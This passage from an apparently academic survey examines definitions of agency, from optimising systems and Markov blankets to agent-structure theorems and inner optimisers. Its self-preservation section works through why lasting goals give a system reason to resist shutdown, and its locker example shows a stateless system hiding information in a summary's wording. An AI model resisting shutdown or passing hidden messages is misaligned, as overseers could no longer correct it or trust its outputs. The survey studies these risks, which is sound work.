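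Agency also differs from velocity in that some frames predict better than others. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on how much their countries would pollute. They then changed the citizens' preferences and tested whether treating each country as a single agent predicted the new pollution levels. When each country adopted its median vote, the average error, summed over countries, was 0.14, compared with 1.25 for a baseline that ignored the change in preferences. When a randomly chosen citizen decided for each country, the error was 5.08, slightly worse than the baseline's 4.65. The simulation was deliberately simple, and a random choice is hard for any model to predict. Still, the results illustrate that an observer can choose to call a country an agent but can't choose how well this predicts what the country does.

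Agency therefore looks relative to a frame rather than subjective. Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, which is too strong if they mean that nothing favours one frame over another. They themselves suggest that predictive power might be a basis for choosing, but nobody has yet shown that it would single out one frame.

### The eye of the beholder

Rajcic and Søgaard make the stronger claim that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Their case against behavioural tests includes the practical difficulties with stones, empty mazes and interacting mice, but their most general objection is that one can add a condition to any description of a goal and ask whether the system has the more specific goal instead. A mouse might want a particular cheese, want it now or for later, or want cheese only with olives. If its goal is to obtain cheese, it isn't obvious whether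 legally owning the cheese would satisfy that goal.

Internal tests don't need an exact definition of the goal, because a researcher can train a classifier on examples. Rajcic and Søgaard raise two conceptual objections to these tests. The first is *multiple realisability*: different systems, or different parts of one system, can pursue the same goal through entirely different internal processes. They think this explains why their classifiers couldn't tell from networks' weights which task the networks had learned.

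The second is *externalism*, the view that facts outside a system partly determine its goal. A mouse may be searching for cheese even if it is only aware of searching for something yellow, and an astronaut traveling to the Evening Star is traveling to Venus whether or not she knows they are the same. If externalism is true, even a complete record of the system's internal states might not identify its goal.

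Rajcic and Søgaard also cite research in which El-Gaby and colleagues found brain activity in mice that tracks progress through a task. They take this as evidence that an animal can reach a goal without representing it. If so, a search for an internal representation of cheese could fail even in a mouse that reliably finds the cheese.

The best reply to the objection about precision is that experiments can answer many of the questions. Experimenters can replace the cheese with cream cheese, or make it edible only tomorrow, and see whether the mouse's policy changes. If it does not, the more specific goal was wrong. Some conditions will always remain untested, but the same is true of other measurements. A chemist who finds that a metal conducts electricity has not tested it at every temperature.

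Behavioural experiments also avoid much of the trouble with internal tests, since they do not depend on how a system works inside. To find out whether the mouse is tracking cheese or yellow things, experimenters can dye the cheese blue and put a yellow block elsewhere. No experiment can separate the Evening Star from Venus in the astronaut's case, because they are the same planet, but predicting where she will go does not require separating them.

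Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measurement reveals only how well a framework fits a system. That fit can still be objective, but their conclusion counts against reporting a single score as a property of the system alone. They accept the measures as useful tools if researchers state their assumptions and use them only where those assumptions are appropriate.

Rajcic and Søgaard recommend observing how systems behave in realistic simulations of many interacting agents, instead of measuring their goals. This would help with goals that emerge only through interaction, which tests of one system in isolation are likely to miss. The observer would still have to choose what to simulate and which outcomes to record. Rajcic and Søgaard also accept that a simulation may stop being relevant as people use AI systems in new ways.

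### Non-agency in every frame, or in a named one

If agency is relative to a frame, so is its absence. Write Agent(S, F) for the claim that system S is an agent in frame F. Someone who says that S is not an agent could mean either of two things:

- for every admissible frame F, not Agent(S, F);
- for one named frame F₀, not Agent(S, F₀).

The claim about every frame has to limit which frames are admissible, because otherwise nothing satisfies it. Jørgensen and colleagues call an agent *non-trivial* only if its policy also changes in response to changes elsewhere, which excludes systems that count as agents only because their utility function is constant. The stone fails this condition. But a program that prints zero whatever its input could still be an agent in a frame that includes its programmer, who would have written something else if printing zero had different effects.

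The admissible frames should therefore exclude the designers' own decisions, but a reasonable compromise is to include automatic training. If training were excluded too, a frozen network trained to resist shutdown could pass as a non-agent, and the claim would be too weak.

Changing how training scores a weather forecaster's forecasts would produce a different forecaster. In a frame that includes training and the score, the forecasts are therefore decisions and the score is their utility. As with Kosoy's score and MEG, a specification that forbids every goal, including accuracy, would exclude good forecasters. The specification must instead allow training to respond to how the weather behaves and how the forecasts are scored, but not to what people do when they read them. One could test this by changing how readers react, retraining the forecaster and comparing the two sets of forecasts.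 Training that used data already influenced by earlier forecasts could fail this test for the same reason as the recommender.

A specification that names its frame is easier to check, but its guarantee may not hold in other frames. Jørgensen and colleagues prove one case in which it does. If none of the mechanisms that make up a component in a detailed frame respond to anything else, then the component is not a non-trivial agent in any coarser frame that meets three conditions. The coarser frame must be a valid simplification of the detailed one, every change to its mechanisms must correspond to some change in the detailed frame, and it must keep all the distinctions between the component's inputs.

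Without the condition on inputs, a fixed rule can appear to adapt. Suppose a thermostat turns on below 18°C, but the coarser frame records only whether the room is below 20°C. If the weather gets colder, a larger share of the readings below 20°C will also be below 18°C. The thermostat will then turn on more often for the same recorded input, although its rule has not changed.

Even within one frame, finding an agent is much easier than ruling one out. A single change of policy in response to changed consequences can be enough to reveal a decision, but ruling out agency requires a negative result from every relevant experiment. For ten two-valued variables, Kenton and colleagues' basic search could need 10 × 9 × 2⁸ = 23,040 comparisons, and real mechanisms have far more than two settings.

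A careful choice of variables reduces this burden. Kenton and colleagues note that if a model leaves out a system's true utility but includes the variables that directly affect it, their procedure labels those variables as utilities instead. An observer therefore doesn't have to list every goal a forecaster might have about elections, markets or umbrella sales. If the forecaster influences these things only through readers' reactions to its forecasts, the observer need only vary those reactions and check that the forecaster's policy stays the same. The exception is influence like the teacher's, which comes from a known policy and not from any single forecast.

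## Three kinds of persistence

The definitions so far depend on how a system chooses its outputs, or on how it would choose if their effects changed. Other accounts tie agency to something that lasts, which may be a target state that the system keeps returning to, a boundary between the system and its surroundings, or information that the system carries from one use to the next. All three are called "persistence", but a system can have one kind without another. For example, a notebook keeps information for years but has no target state, and a ball that keeps returning to the bottom of a bowl stores no record of where it has been.

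### Returning to a target

In *The ground of optimization* (2020), Alex Flint defines an *optimising system* as one that tends towards a small set of states, the *target set*, from anywhere in a larger set, the *basin of attraction*, even if something disturbs it on the way. For a ball in a bowl, the basin is the inside of the bowl and the target is the bottom. The ball rolls back if somebody pushes it partway up the side, but not if they push it over the rim.

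A satellite does not qualify, because it stays in its new orbit after a nudge. Neither does the cap on a bottle of water, which keeps water in but doesn't bring back a molecule that has escaped. The target set is therefore no smaller than the basin.

One of Flint's examples is a program that finds the square root of 2. It starts from a guess x and repeatedly moves the guess a little way downhill on the function (x² − 2)². Most programs fail if someone overwrites an important variable while they are running, but this one continues from the new value and can still reach the same answer. With Flint's step size, it recovers from any positive value up to about 15, but −1 sends it to −√2, and zero makes it stop at once. The basin is therefore smaller than Flint says, since he takes it to be every number the variable can hold.

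Flint's definition applies to whole physical systems, so it covers a chess engine only together with a board and an opponent. The target set contains the positions in which the engine has won, and the basin contains the positions from which it beats that opponent. If someone moves one of the engine's pawns between turns, the engine works out a new plan from the altered position and probably still wins. A thermostat also qualifies, together with its heater and room. A neural network that classifies an image in a single pass does not qualify, and a single-pass weather forecaster should not either.

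The ball and the chess engine both qualify, so the definition does not single out agents. Flint doesn't intend it to, and he counts a growing tree as an optimising system that is not an agent. He suggests comparing optimising systems by three properties:

- *Robustness* is the range of disturbances a system can absorb. A barrier stops a ball from rolling to the bottom of a valley, but a robot with the goal of getting it there can lift it over.
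- *Duality* is the extent to which one part of the system does the optimising and another part undergoes it. A chess engine and its board divide cleanly, but a tree doesn't divide this way at all.
- *Retargetability* is how easily a microscopic change gives the system a different target. Reversing a sign in the engine's scoring code could make it play to lose, whereas no tiny change will send the ball somewhere else.

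These properties help, but none reliably indicates agency. The square-root program is as retargetable as the chess engine, since replacing the 2 with a 3 makes it find √3. Duality is also unreliable. Flint expects the optimising part of a highly dualistic system to be fragile, but an AI system that repaired its own damaged servers would be less fragile than today's robots and no less of an agent.

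One objection to the definition is that it covers a metal bar whose temperature evens out after someone heats one end. *Defining optimization* calls such cases "boring optimization", because people usually care about optimisation that is surprising or impressive. Another objection is that the apparent strength of the optimisation depends on how an observer describes the states. A program that keeps setting a variable to zero has one target state out of 256 if the variable has 8 bits, and one out of about 18 billion billion if it has 64, although the task is no harder.

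Another difficulty is that the definition requires a process that takes time. One program might find the value of x that minimises x² − 6x by moving downhill step by step, and another by calculating 6/2. Both return 3, but only the first is an optimising system. Forbidding optimising systems would therefore exclude the first program and allow the second, even though they compute the same answer.

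The definition also doesn't settle whether a component of a system is an optimiser. The researcher Daniel Filan had asked whether a person's liver optimises for their income, since they would earn nothing without it. Flint replies that the question has no answer, just as nobody can say whether a planet or its star does the orbiting. This is a problem for anyone who wants to certify a predictor, because a predictor in use is a component of a larger system.

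### Keeping a boundary

Accounts inspired by biology start from the system instead of its target. A cell whose membrane breaks down soon stops being a cell, so perhaps an agent is something that keeps itself distinct from its surroundings. The neuroscientist Karl Friston and others describe this separation with a *Markov blanket*, a term from Judea Pearl's work on probability. A set of variables b is a Markov blanket between internal states μ and external states η if

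p(μ, η | b) = p(μ | b) p(η | b).

Someone who already knows the state of the blanket learns nothing more about the outside by learning what is inside. *The Markov blankets of life* (Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues, 2018) gives the cell as an example and divides the blanket into *sensory* states, which the outside influences but the inside does not, and *active* states, which the inside influences but the outside does not.

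Friston's *free energy principle* holds that the inside of such a system can be treated as inferring what lies outside, by minimising a quantity called free energy. For an observation x and a belief q about the hidden state of the world, Levine writes this as

F(q, x) = KL(q ‖ p(· | x)) − log p(x).

The first term measures how far the belief is from the Bayesian posterior, and is zero if they match. The second term is the surprise of the observation. Perception lowers free energy by changing the belief, and action lowers it by changing what the system observes.

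Suppose a creature expects to be somewhere warm with probability 0.9, and its senses are right 90 per cent of the time. It expects to feel warm with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Suppose it feels cold instead. The surprise is −ln 0.18, or 1.71 nats. The posterior probability that the place is warm is now 50 per cent, so if the creature keeps its old belief, its free energy is 2.08. Revising the belief to match the posterior lowers this to 1.71, the minimum for any belief. If the creature then walks into the sun and feels warm, its free energy can fall to 0.20. In this example, action reduces free energy about four times as much as perception does.

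A system that "only reduces prediction error" may therefore still be an agent. A base model in training can reduce its error only by predicting better, because the text it learns from is fixed. A system whose outputs influence the data it later has to predict could also reduce its error by changing that data. Whether it does depends on how its designers train it and how it selects its outputs.

Levine describes an extreme case in which an agent that minimised surprise relative to its own predictions would look for the most predictable place, such as a dark, quiet room. The standard remedies are to give the agent a separate goal distribution and to make it value information. The first does not help someone who wants a predictor without goals.

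### Whether blankets pick out agents

Kirchhoff and colleagues accept that their account applies to systems such as coupled pendulums, which few people would call autonomous. They respond by distinguishing *mere* active inference from *adaptive* active inference, in which an organism can also change how it interacts with its environment. The distinction is sensible, but it means that adaptation, rather than the blanket, identifies the agent.

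Other papers apply Markov blankets even more widely. *Answering Schrödinger's question* suggests that carefully chosen nodes of the World Wide Web could form a blanket. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) uses blankets to define types of physical object in general.

Some critics make the opposite complaint, that blankets are rarer than the free energy principle requires. Early papers on the principle assumed that a blanket forms whenever the inside and outside have no direct connection. *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022) argues that this assumption often fails in systems away from equilibrium, which include all living things.

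In *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?*, Pearson (2026) tested the condition on a simulated chemical reaction. The reaction produces spots that grow, divide, compete for a nutrient and die, so they seem good candidates for having blankets. Pearson took the blanket to be the flow of chemicals across a spot's edge, and measured the average concentration of one chemical in the spot's core and in a ring just outside its edge. Across 96,315 observations, taking the flow into account removed only about 38 per cent of the variance that the two concentrations shared.

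A more general measure of dependence, which also detects nonlinear relationships, rose from 0.075 to 0.130 nats. Pearson's explanation is that the flow depends on the difference between the concentrations on the two sides. Someone who knows the difference and one of the concentrations can work out the other, so knowing the flow makes the inside concentration more informative about the outside one.

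Using the concentrations at the edge as the blanket worked slightly better, reducing the dependence by about a fifth. A band of surrounding fluid about as thick as a spot's radius did screen off everything beyond it. But Pearson points out that any field with short-range interactions would behave this way, so the result "is not evidence of inference". The experiment used averages and tested only a few blankets, so another choice might still work.

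In *One person's modus ponens*, Ramstead (2022) defends the principle by arguing that, as the number of dimensions grows, "essentially all systems" have "soft" blankets, which do not seal the inside off completely. The strict condition seems to exclude things that look like organisms, so this looser one may rescue the principle's generality. But a property that essentially all systems have can't distinguish agents from anything else.

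Even a genuine blanket might not support the claims about inference. *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (2020) found that several steps do not hold in an influential early argument that the inside of a blanket encodes Bayesian beliefs about the outside. The critique does not refute later versions of the argument, which make a different claim.

Researchers also disagree about whether blankets are real boundaries or only a modelling tool. Bruineberg and colleagues separate these two uses and warn against arguing from one to the other. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, welcome the distinction but see a continuum between the two uses. The warning seems more important than the continuum for a test of agency, because an observer can often draw a blanket around part of a model without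 finding anything that maintains that blanket.

### Maintaining oneself

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, set a stricter standard, with three conditions. *Individuality* requires that the system itself, not an observer, distinguishes it from its surroundings. *Interactional asymmetry* requires that the system is an active source of what happens between it and its environment. *Normativity* requires that it regulates this activity according to norms that come from the system, so that it can succeed or fail by its own standards. They illustrate the conditions with five cases:

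| Case | Individuality | Asymmetry | Own norms | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell taking in water by passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if this benefits the cell | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten that its mother is warming | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Asymmetry is the hardest of these to define. Barandiaran and colleagues propose that an agent *modulates* the interaction. A gliding bird's small wing movements change how the wind carries it, and a cliff diver's muscles take the diver from standing on rock to falling through air. Asymmetry can't simply mean that the agent supplies the energy, because the wind supplies most of the bird's. Statistical influence isn't enough to define it either, because someone who falls off the cliff moves in almost the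 same way as the diver after the first instant.

Their full definition combines the three conditions. An agent is a network of processes that depend on and sustain one another, and it adjusts its interaction with the environment in ways that help keep the network going. The processes don't have to be biological (they could be habits, for example), but they do have to be precarious, meaning that each would run down without the others. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, contrasts the goals of such systems with equilibria. A ball comes to rest at the bottom of a bowl and stays there, whereas a cell that reaches equilibrium with its surroundings is dead.

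A thermostat fails this definition because somebody else chose its target temperature and it does nothing to keep itself in existence. AlphaGo and a chess engine fail for similar reasons. *Transforming Agency. On the mode of existence of Large Language Models* (2024) applies the three conditions to ChatGPT and concludes that it is not an autonomous agent. People maintain it, its training objective comes from outside, and nothing it does puts its existence at risk.

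Biehl, Ikegami and Polani's proposal starts more inclusively. *A minimalist account of agency in physics*, by Barzegar, Margoni and Oriti, summarises it as first identifying "integrated spatiotemporal patterns", which are persisting things of any kind, including rocks, crystals, bacteria and animals. The proposal then uses perception, action and goal-directedness to pick out the agents among them. Persistence is therefore necessary for agency on this account, but it does little to separate agents from other things. Barzegar and colleagues object that both this proposal and Barandiaran and colleagues' rely on notions such as perception and action, which themselves need explaining.

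For safety, the main problem with requiring self-maintenance is that dangerous systems can fail to qualify as agents. A system that plans well and resists shutdown might depend entirely on technicians to keep its servers running, so it would not be an agent under Barandiaran and colleagues' definition.

### Remembering between uses

A *stateless* function computes each output from the current input, perhaps with some fresh randomness, and keeps nothing afterwards. It can't use information from one query in the next unless that information reaches it from outside.

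Suppose a stateless system aims to get a parcel into an unlocked locker. The first query contains a maintenance log, which shows that either locker A or locker B is unlocked, and asks for a summary. The second query comes from someone else and asks only which locker to use for a parcel. If x₁ and x₂ are the inputs and r₁ and r₂ are independent random numbers, the outputs are

a₁ = f(x₁, r₁) and a₂ = f(x₂, r₂).

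The second query is the same whichever locker is unlocked, so a₂ cannot depend on the log. If the two lockers are equally likely to be unlocked, the system picks the unlocked one half the time.

Suppose the office software attaches the first answer to the second query, so that x₂ consists of the question and a₁. If the summary names the unlocked locker, the system can pick that locker every time. Removing the lockers' names from the summary might not prevent this. The system could begin the summary with "Today" if locker A is unlocked and "This morning" if locker B is, then decode the opening words when it answers the second query. It doesn't need to store the code between queries, because the same fixed function writes and reads the summary.

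Stored outputs can restore the link, but so can the second person, by pasting the log into the question or mentioning something that happened because of the first answer. Similarly, Barandiaran and colleagues point out that a robot that only reacts to its current input can sometimes solve tasks that seem to need memory, because its movements change what it senses next. For example, after a robot turns towards a lamp, its orientation records the lamp's direction.

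*Transforming Agency. On the mode of existence of Large Language Models* describes the same effect in language models. GPT-3 keeps no internal record of what it has processed, but the software adds each new word fragment to the text and feeds the whole text back in. The paper compares this to the film *Memento*, whose hero cannot form new memories and uses notes and photographs to pursue his goal. A model can therefore carry out a plan over a whole page even though it is stateless from one word fragment to the next. Deployed systems often add external memory, which carries information from one conversation to another.

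A system can carry out some plans without any link between queries. If it always recommends locker A, it will steer parcels there for as long as people keep asking it. Statelessness prevents a system from acting on what it learned in an earlier query, but not from having the same goal in every query.

### Lasting goals and self-preservation

The usual argument that goals give a system a reason to resist shutdown depends on how long those goals last. Suppose a system assigns a value of 1 to each day on which its target holds, and there is a 10 per cent chance that someone will permanently switch it off tonight. It could prevent this, but doing so would reduce its total value by 0.5. If its goal covers only today, prevention loses 0.5 and gains nothing. If its goal covers the next 100 days and the target would fail without it, prevention has an expected gain of 0.1 × 100, or 10.

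The argument works only if the system accounts for shutdown when choosing what to do. A thermostat has a lasting target but cannot represent a power cut, and an ordinary chess engine evaluates only board positions. The argument also requires the target to depend on the system continuing to run. Someone who wants a statue to remain standing has less reason to stay alive for its sake than someone who wants a garden to stay weeded, because the garden needs regular work.

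*Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments* (Kapelko, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from active inference. Its definition of an agent includes *empowerment*, which measures how much a system's actions can influence what it will later observe. A system that is off has no influence, so maximising empowerment favours staying on. This result follows almost directly from including empowerment in the definition, which Kapelko acknowledges has rather weak formal foundations.

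Barandiaran and colleagues treat self-preservation as part of what makes an organism an agent, rather than as a means to some other goal, because an organism's norms come from what it needs to continue existing. Removing a system's other goals would therefore remove the usual reason for it to resist shutdown, but would not remove an independent drive to maintain itself.

### What forbidding each kind would cost

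None of the definitions in the earlier sections strictly requires any of the three. A policy can maximise a utility function, or score highly on MEG, in a single choice. Kenton and colleagues require a system to respond when the consequences of its actions change, which takes either some form of learning or an input that describes the change. Flint requires a lasting target for optimisation, but not specifically for agency. The free energy account requires a lasting boundary. Barandiaran and colleagues require a boundary that the system itself maintains, as well as regulation over time, but not a record of earlier queries.

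A ban on Markov blankets would exclude almost every physical object, including the computer that runs the predictor. A forecaster can be accurate without repairing itself, so a ban on self-maintenance would sacrifice very little. It would also achieve little, because it would still allow a chess engine, which does not maintain itself.

If a ban on returning to a target covered what happens inside the computation, it would rule out the square-root program and many other numerical methods that work by successive correction. It would also rule out the usual way of training neural networks, which moves their weights step by step towards lower error and can often recover if someone disturbs them. A more practical rule would allow targets inside the calculation, such as an accurate answer, and forbid targets in the world outside it. Someone would then have to specify which targets are forbidden,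 as with Kosoy's score and MEG.

A ban on memory between uses is easier to state, and Bengio and colleagues adopt one for the Predictor in their Scientist AI design. Users then have to supply the relevant background every time, and the system can't learn from a correction until someone retrains it. This is particularly awkward for long projects. A scientist who wants help with a month of experiments will probably paste yesterday's answers into today's question, so the system's earlier outputs will still affect its later ones.

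## Whether agent-like behaviour requires an agent-like mechanism

A system that keeps no memory between uses could still consider several answers to a single query, predict what each would bring about, and return the one with the best predicted result. Someone who saw only the answer might not notice. But if only such a mechanism could produce certain behaviour, observing that behaviour would show that the mechanism was there.

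The *agent structure problem* is the question of whether systems that behave like agents must have *agent structure*, meaning an internal mechanism that represents outcomes and uses them to select outputs. *Behavior versus structure* gives the example of two sorting programs, quicksort and bubblesort, which take different steps but return the same sorted list. The difference hardly matters there because the results match for every list. The answer matters most for untested inputs, where two AI systems that gave the same outputs on every test may behave differently, depending on their internal mechanisms.

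### Three versions of the problem

Dovetail's *Agent structure problem*, a page by a group that studies agent theory, traces the current discussion to a short 2019 post by Scott Garrabrant. Garrabrant said his question was not well specified. He suggested that an agent-like architecture might have a world-model and a goal, and search for an output that the model predicts will lead to the goal. He conjectured that if a program behaves like an agent, such an architecture must exist in the program, in its causal history, or in the process that brought the program to someone's attention.

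The conjecture allows for creatures like the Sphex wasp, which repeats the same routine whenever it meets the same stimulus. The wasp may not search for anything, but the evolutionary process that produced it arguably did. Kenton and colleagues treat the thermostat and its designers in much the same way. Counting the process that produced a system makes the conjecture more plausible but less useful for inspecting a neural network, because every trained network was produced by optimisation.

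In *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, Wentworth (2022) hopes to show that a system very likely contains a world-model and a search process if it robustly steers distant parts of the world into a small share of their possible states. The probability would approach 1 as the system becomes larger or more powerful. Another researcher, Thomas Kwa, offered $5,000 for a precise statement and proof of this claim.

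Wentworth uses "search" to mean a component that accepts any goal from a broad range, returns a plan for achieving it, and interacts with the rest of the system only through those goals and plans. He does not mean trying every action in turn. A proof that a system behaves *as if* it had such a component would earn no credit.

Alex Flint, who proposed the definition of optimising systems, replied that modelling and planning need not be separate. One agent might learn its world-model by gradual adjustment and then improve its plan in the same way. Another could start with a rough plan, draw several candidate models at random, and adjust the plan a little for each, giving more weight to models that fit the data. The second agent should arrive at the same plan without storing its overall beliefs about the world, so an inspector who searched its memory for a world-model would find none. Because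 this agent needs more computation, Flint thought it would be more interesting to prove that the most efficient agents must keep modelling and planning separate.

In 2024, Alex Altair sketched what a theorem might look like. A policy and an environment take turns. The policy receives an observation, updates its memory and outputs an action, which changes the environment. Researchers run every policy from some class in a wide range of environments for t steps. They then keep only the policies that come within δ of ideal performance and take at most n bits to describe:

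POL(t, δ, n) = {π : perf(π, t) ≥ ideal − δ and len(π) ≤ n}.

A function struct(π) measures how closely a policy's internal workings resemble a world-model, a planning module and a representation of values, on a scale from 0 to 1. The theorem would supply a function ε such that

struct(π) ≥ 1 − ε(t, δ, n) for every π in POL(t, δ, n),

with ε approaching zero as t grows and δ shrinks. Anyone who knew a network's size, how long it had run and how well it had performed could then calculate the least agent structure it could have.

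Altair does not call this a conjecture, because nobody has defined struct or several of the other terms. The environments also have to be varied enough, because if they were all mazes without loops, a policy that always followed the left-hand wall would get out every time without planning.

### Lookup tables

The limit on length is meant to exclude *lookup tables*, which list an output for every input. *GAZP vs. GLUT* gives the example of a programmer who stores the products of all pairs of numbers up to 100 in a table of 10,000 entries instead of multiplying them when needed. In principle, a table could copy any agent's behaviour perfectly without predicting or searching for anything, so behaviour alone can never prove that a system has agent structure.

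But tables grow very quickly. If a system can receive 10 different observations at each of 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences, and a full table needs an entry for each. Even at one bit per entry, the table would take 12.5 million terabytes. A network with a trillion parameters of 16 bits each is about six million times smaller. If the network does as well as the table, it must compress the table by exploiting regularities in the task. Altair hopes that when the environments are varied enough, the compressed version has to involve something like planning.

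Part of this is easy to prove. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* (2025) calculates the smallest table that could pass a given set of tests. If a program gives correct answers to m inputs, and all the inputs and outputs are different, a table has to store 2m distinct entries. Distinguishing that many entries takes log₂(2m) bits each, so the table needs at least

2m log₂(2m) bits.

A program of a million bits that passes about 31,400 such tests therefore can't be a lookup table. The post calls this a "very weak" *selection theorem*, meaning a result that lets us infer a system's structure from its performance. It doesn't show which other structure the program has.

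Commenters pointed out that most real programs mix tables with calculation. For example, a program that squares a number's last digit might calculate the digit and then look up its square in a ten-entry table. The post counts this as really computing the function, because the program is short and works for every number. The same reasoning doesn't separate agents from non-agents, since an agent could look up its first few moves and plan the rest.

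No one has proved anything close to Altair's full statement, and Dovetail calls the problem a "pre-formal conjecture". The group would also welcome a negative answer, because it would mean that reliable, capable systems can exist without agent structure, and it expects such systems to be less dangerous. They would not always be, since a lookup table that copied a dangerous agent would do the same harm as the agent on every input it covered.

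### From control to information

A more substantial theorem concerns what a system must know about its environment in order to control it. *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* (2025) explains this result, which Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd published in 2004. Let X be the initial state of an environment, A the action a system takes, and Y the resulting state. The theorem says that

H(X) − H(Y) ≤ B + I(X; A).

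The left side is the reduction in entropy, or uncertainty about the environment's state. B is the largest reduction any policy could achieve from any initial distribution of states without observing the environment. I(X; A) is the *mutual information* between the state and the action, the number of bits that knowing one reveals about the other. A system that reduces entropy by more than B must therefore take in information about the environment.

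In the post's example, a computer secretly picks a string of five bits, and a player enters another. If they match, the computer outputs 00000; otherwise it outputs its own string. The output would have 5 bits of entropy if the player did nothing useful. A player who sees none of the string can reduce this only to 4.94 bits, one who sees the first two bits can reduce it to 4.63, and one who sees all five can reduce it to zero.

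B is 1 bit in this game. A player reaches this value by entering 11111 when the computer's string is equally likely to be 00000 or 11111, because the output is then always 00000. The theorem therefore implies that the perfect player has at least 4 bits of information about the computer's string, and it actually has 5.

This doesn't show that the player has a world-model, since copying a string doesn't involve predicting anything. According to the post, mutual information is probably necessary for a world-model but not sufficient. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers*, measure how much an optimal policy reveals about its environment over many steps. They also make no claim about the form the information takes inside the agent.

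### Good regulators and interpretation maps

The best-known and most disputed theorem of this kind comes from Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970). The paper claims that any regulator that is both as successful and as simple as possible must share the structure of the system it regulates. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, explain that the proof shows only that, under strong assumptions, a regulator that minimises the entropy of its environment must follow a deterministic policy. Conant and Ashby count this policy as the model, even if it gives the same output in every situation.

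Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a more general theorem by changing what it means to have a model. An observer assigns each of the system's internal states a belief, which is a set of states the environment might be in. The assignment is consistent if, whenever the system acts and receives a signal, the belief assigned to its next internal state includes every possibility the signal has not ruled out. They prove that a system can keep its environment within acceptable limits indefinitely if and only if an observer can consistently interpret the system as believing that the environment is within those limits. The proof covers deterministic systems that change in discrete steps.

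For example, suppose a thermostat controls a room that warms by one degree per step when the heater is on and cools by one degree when it is off. After each step, the thermostat turns the heater on if the room is below 20°C and off otherwise. The acceptable temperatures are 18 to 21°C. An observer can assign the thermostat the belief "the room is at 18 or 19" when the heater is on and "the room is at 20 or 21" when it is off. These beliefs remain correct at every step. The narrower beliefs "19" and "20" also remain correct if the room starts at 19 with the heater on or at 20 with it off. The theorem gives no reason to prefer either interpretation.

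The theorem also covers a doorstop, which has only one internal state. An observer can interpret it as always believing that the door is where it should be. Virgo and colleagues accept this but call the model trivial, because the belief never changes. They contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue. Most systems fall somewhere in between, and they do not yet have a measure of how trivial a model is.

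Biehl and Virgo's earlier definition of an agent uses the same kind of interpretation map, but with probabilities. The observer proposes a decision problem in which part of the world's state is hidden, and a map ψ from each internal state of the machine to a belief, which is a probability distribution over the hidden part. If a signal moves the machine from state x to state x′, ψ(x′) must be the distribution obtained by updating ψ(x) on that signal with Bayes's rule. The machine is an agent if it meets this condition and its output in every state x is the best one given the belief ψ(x).

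Although this definition depends on internal states, it doesn't require a search. A lookup table qualifies if its listed outputs are optimal, because its current row records every observation so far and the observer can map each row to the posterior after those observations. A weather forecaster that updates by Bayes's rule also qualifies, for the problem of giving accurate forecasts. Even a stone qualifies for a problem in which every output is equally good. As with Kosoy's score and MEG, a specification would therefore need to list what it forbids.

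### World-models in general agents

Richens and colleagues try to prove that capable agents know how the world works, not just that an observer can attribute beliefs to them. The agents they consider take a goal as input. A goal can be a sequence of steps, such as finding an engineer and then reporting a fault, or a choice between such sequences. Its *depth* is the number of steps in the longest sequence. An agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal of depth at most n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible.

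The environment has a finite number of states, which the agent can observe fully. Its laws never change, every state is reachable from every other, and at least two actions are available. Let P be the true probability that an action leads from one state to another. Richens and colleagues prove that an observer can calculate an estimate P̂ from the agent's policy alone, with an error of at most

√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

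For a transition with a probability of one half and an agent with a failure rate of 10 per cent, the error is at most about 0.105 if the agent can handle goals of 51 steps, and at most about 0.0105 if it can handle goals of 5,001 steps. An agent that is competent at long goals therefore needs an accurate model, although the model need not cover rare events.

The calculation uses the agent's choices between incompatible goals. Suppose a robot's key turns in a stiff lock with some unknown probability. An observer could let the robot choose between turning the key at most three times in ten attempts and turning it more than three times, then repeat the offer with thresholds other than three. The threshold at which the robot changes its choice indicates the probability that the key turns.

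In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, the trained agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and they improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

An agent whose goals concern only the immediate result of its next action is an exception. Richens and colleagues prove that even if it is optimal, its policy need not reveal anything about the transition probabilities. Such an agent therefore doesn't need a world-model, though it may still have one.

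An earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt (2024) concerns changes in the environment instead of changes in the goal. As Richens and colleagues summarise it, an agent that can adapt to a large enough set of these changes must have learned a causal model. This requires more knowledge than adapting to new goals. If a robot knows that pressing a button turns on a light and a fan together, it knows enough for any goal that involves them. But if an electrician disconnects the fan, the robot can't tell whether the light will still work unless it knows whether the light gets its power through the fan.

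### World-models without selection

All of these theorems start with a competent system and conclude that it has information about the world, or that an observer can attribute a model to it. A capable predictor without goals would be the kind of system that Shah described, which has an accurate world-model but does not select its outputs by their consequences. The theorems neither show that such a system is possible nor exclude it, because they do not establish whether a system with a world-model must select its outputs that way.

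Small non-agentic predictors certainly exist. Richens and colleagues' procedure outputs a table of transition probabilities, which predicts the environment but does not select actions. In their experiment, the table needs only 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 numbers. But the procedure has to start with a competent agent, and nobody could write out such a table for the real world. A predictor broad enough to be useful has to be trained, and training may produce more than a world-model.

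### Inner optimisers

An *inner optimiser*, or *mesa-optimiser*, is a trained network that, when it runs, searches for outputs or plans that score well on an objective it represents internally. A chess engine also searches, but programmers wrote its objective and can read it. An inner optimiser's objective instead arises during training, and it may differ from the objective used to train the network.

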